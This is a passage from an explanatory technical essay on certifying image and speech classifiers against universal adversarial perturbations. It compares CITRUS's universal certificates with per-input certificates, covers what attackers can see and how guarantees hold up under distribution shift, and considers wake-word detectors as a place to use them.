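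The formula is also pessimistic because it may count images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation once for each δ. A verifier could avoid this by bounding how many correctly classified clean images a single δ can make the network misclassify. CITRUS's clean accuracy at 8/255 is 63.12%, which is 23.24 points above its certified accuracy. If the verifier showed that no δ causes new errors on more than 23.24% of all images, the guarantee would be 63.12% − 2 × 23.24% ≈ 16.6% for two perturbations and zero for three. The published figures don't prove this limit, because a δ can correct some of the network's mistakes while causing new ones.

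A per-input certificate holds however many perturbations the attacker has prepared, because the certified image is safe under every δ in the box. The SABR network that Müller and colleagues certified at 35.25% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 therefore keeps that guarantee for any m. Against an attacker with two perturbations, this is a better guarantee than CITRUS's published universal figure can provide. CITRUS networks may also have substantial per-input certified accuracy, but Xu and Singh's main results don't include it.

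How much this matters depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who picks among the m perturbations at random, without seeing the input, gains nothing, because the expected error is an average of m error rates that are each at most 1 − c. To do better, the attacker needs some information about the input before applying the perturbation. Choosing a stored perturbation this way may be much easier than computing a new one. Trying ten of them takes ten forward passes through the network, far less work than a 20-step PGD attack. An attacker who has prepared one perturbation per class may not need the network at all, because they can identify the class, such as a truck, by looking at the scene.

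### False security or needless strictness?

Xu and Singh call it overly conservative to certify against per-input perturbations where attackers can't use them. They also warn that a universal certificate could give practitioners "a false sense of security if single-input attacks are feasible". Both statements are right, and which one applies to a given system depends on whether attackers can tailor a perturbation to each input.

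The argument about real time works best when the input doesn't exist until the moment of use, as with a spoken command or a radio signal. It fails when the attacker supplies the input, because someone who uploads a picture to a content filter has the exact file and can spend days on it. It also fails when the attacker can predict the input well enough. A stop sign stays in one place, so an attacker can photograph it from many angles and design a sticker for that sign alone. A universal certificate doesn't cover attacks like these, which are designed for a single input or object.

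A stricter guarantee than the system needs also has a drawback, because per-input certified training gives lower clean accuracy than CITRUS. For a system that is rarely attacked, accuracy on ordinary inputs may matter most. But the developer has to be confident that the attacker can't see the input, and a mistake about this has serious consequences, as the case of two perturbations shows.

Developers can reduce this risk by certifying the same network both per input, which gives a guarantee against an attacker who can see every input, and universally, which gives one against an attacker who can't. This adds little work because RACoon, the verifier used for CITRUS's figures, already starts by running a per-input verifier. A network with 65% universal and 60% per-input certified accuracy would be a much safer choice than one with 67% and 20%, although the second would rank higher on universal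 accuracy alone.

### Inputs that change after certification

When new inputs come from a different distribution than the test images, the guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance d between the two distributions. This distance is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of images differs between them. The images classified correctly under a given δ form one such set, so accuracy under that δ can fall by at most d. With d = 0.1, a population guarantee of 38.8%, as for CITRUS at 8/255, would become 28.8%.

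In practice d is hard to estimate and often close to 1. If a new camera prints a faint logo in the corner of every image, then d = 1 even if the logo has no effect on the network, because none of the old images contain it.

A universal certificate still holds, for a smaller attack, when the camera adds the same pattern to every image. If the pattern changes no pixel by more than ρ, it and the attacker's δ add up to one shared perturbation, so the certificate for ε covers an attacker limited to ε − ρ. With no attacker, the certificate limits the damage from any fixed pattern of up to ε that a faulty sensor adds.

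Certificates for separate classes also help when only the mix of classes changes. Suppose a network has certified universal accuracy of 99% on cars and 60% on bicycles. With equal numbers of both, the guarantee is 79.5%. If the system moves to a city where 90% of the vehicles are bicycles, the guarantee falls to 63.9%, which we can calculate without running the verifier again. This assumes that the bicycles look like those in the test set. Neither calculation covers snow, a new type of vehicle or a camera at a different height.

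The network may also change, and because a certificate applies to one set of weights, every update requires a new proof. Li, Qu and colleagues report that voice-assistant teams retrain their cloud speech models very often, while updates to the wake-word detector are rarer and more difficult because it runs on the device. The detector is therefore one of the more promising places for a universal certificate. It is also small, has only two classes and receives inputs that the attacker can't know in advance. A proof would still have to allow for echoes and timing, and a tune as loud as the speaker's voice would be far larger than any perturbation verifiers can handle now.

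It is unclear whether any deployed system relies on such certificates. Xu and Singh used standard image datasets, as did Jiang and colleagues for their certified results, and neither group presents its results as coming from a system in use. At the larger perturbation sizes, the networks would be too inaccurate for most products, since the CITRUS network for 8/255 misclassifies 37% of clean CIFAR-10 images.
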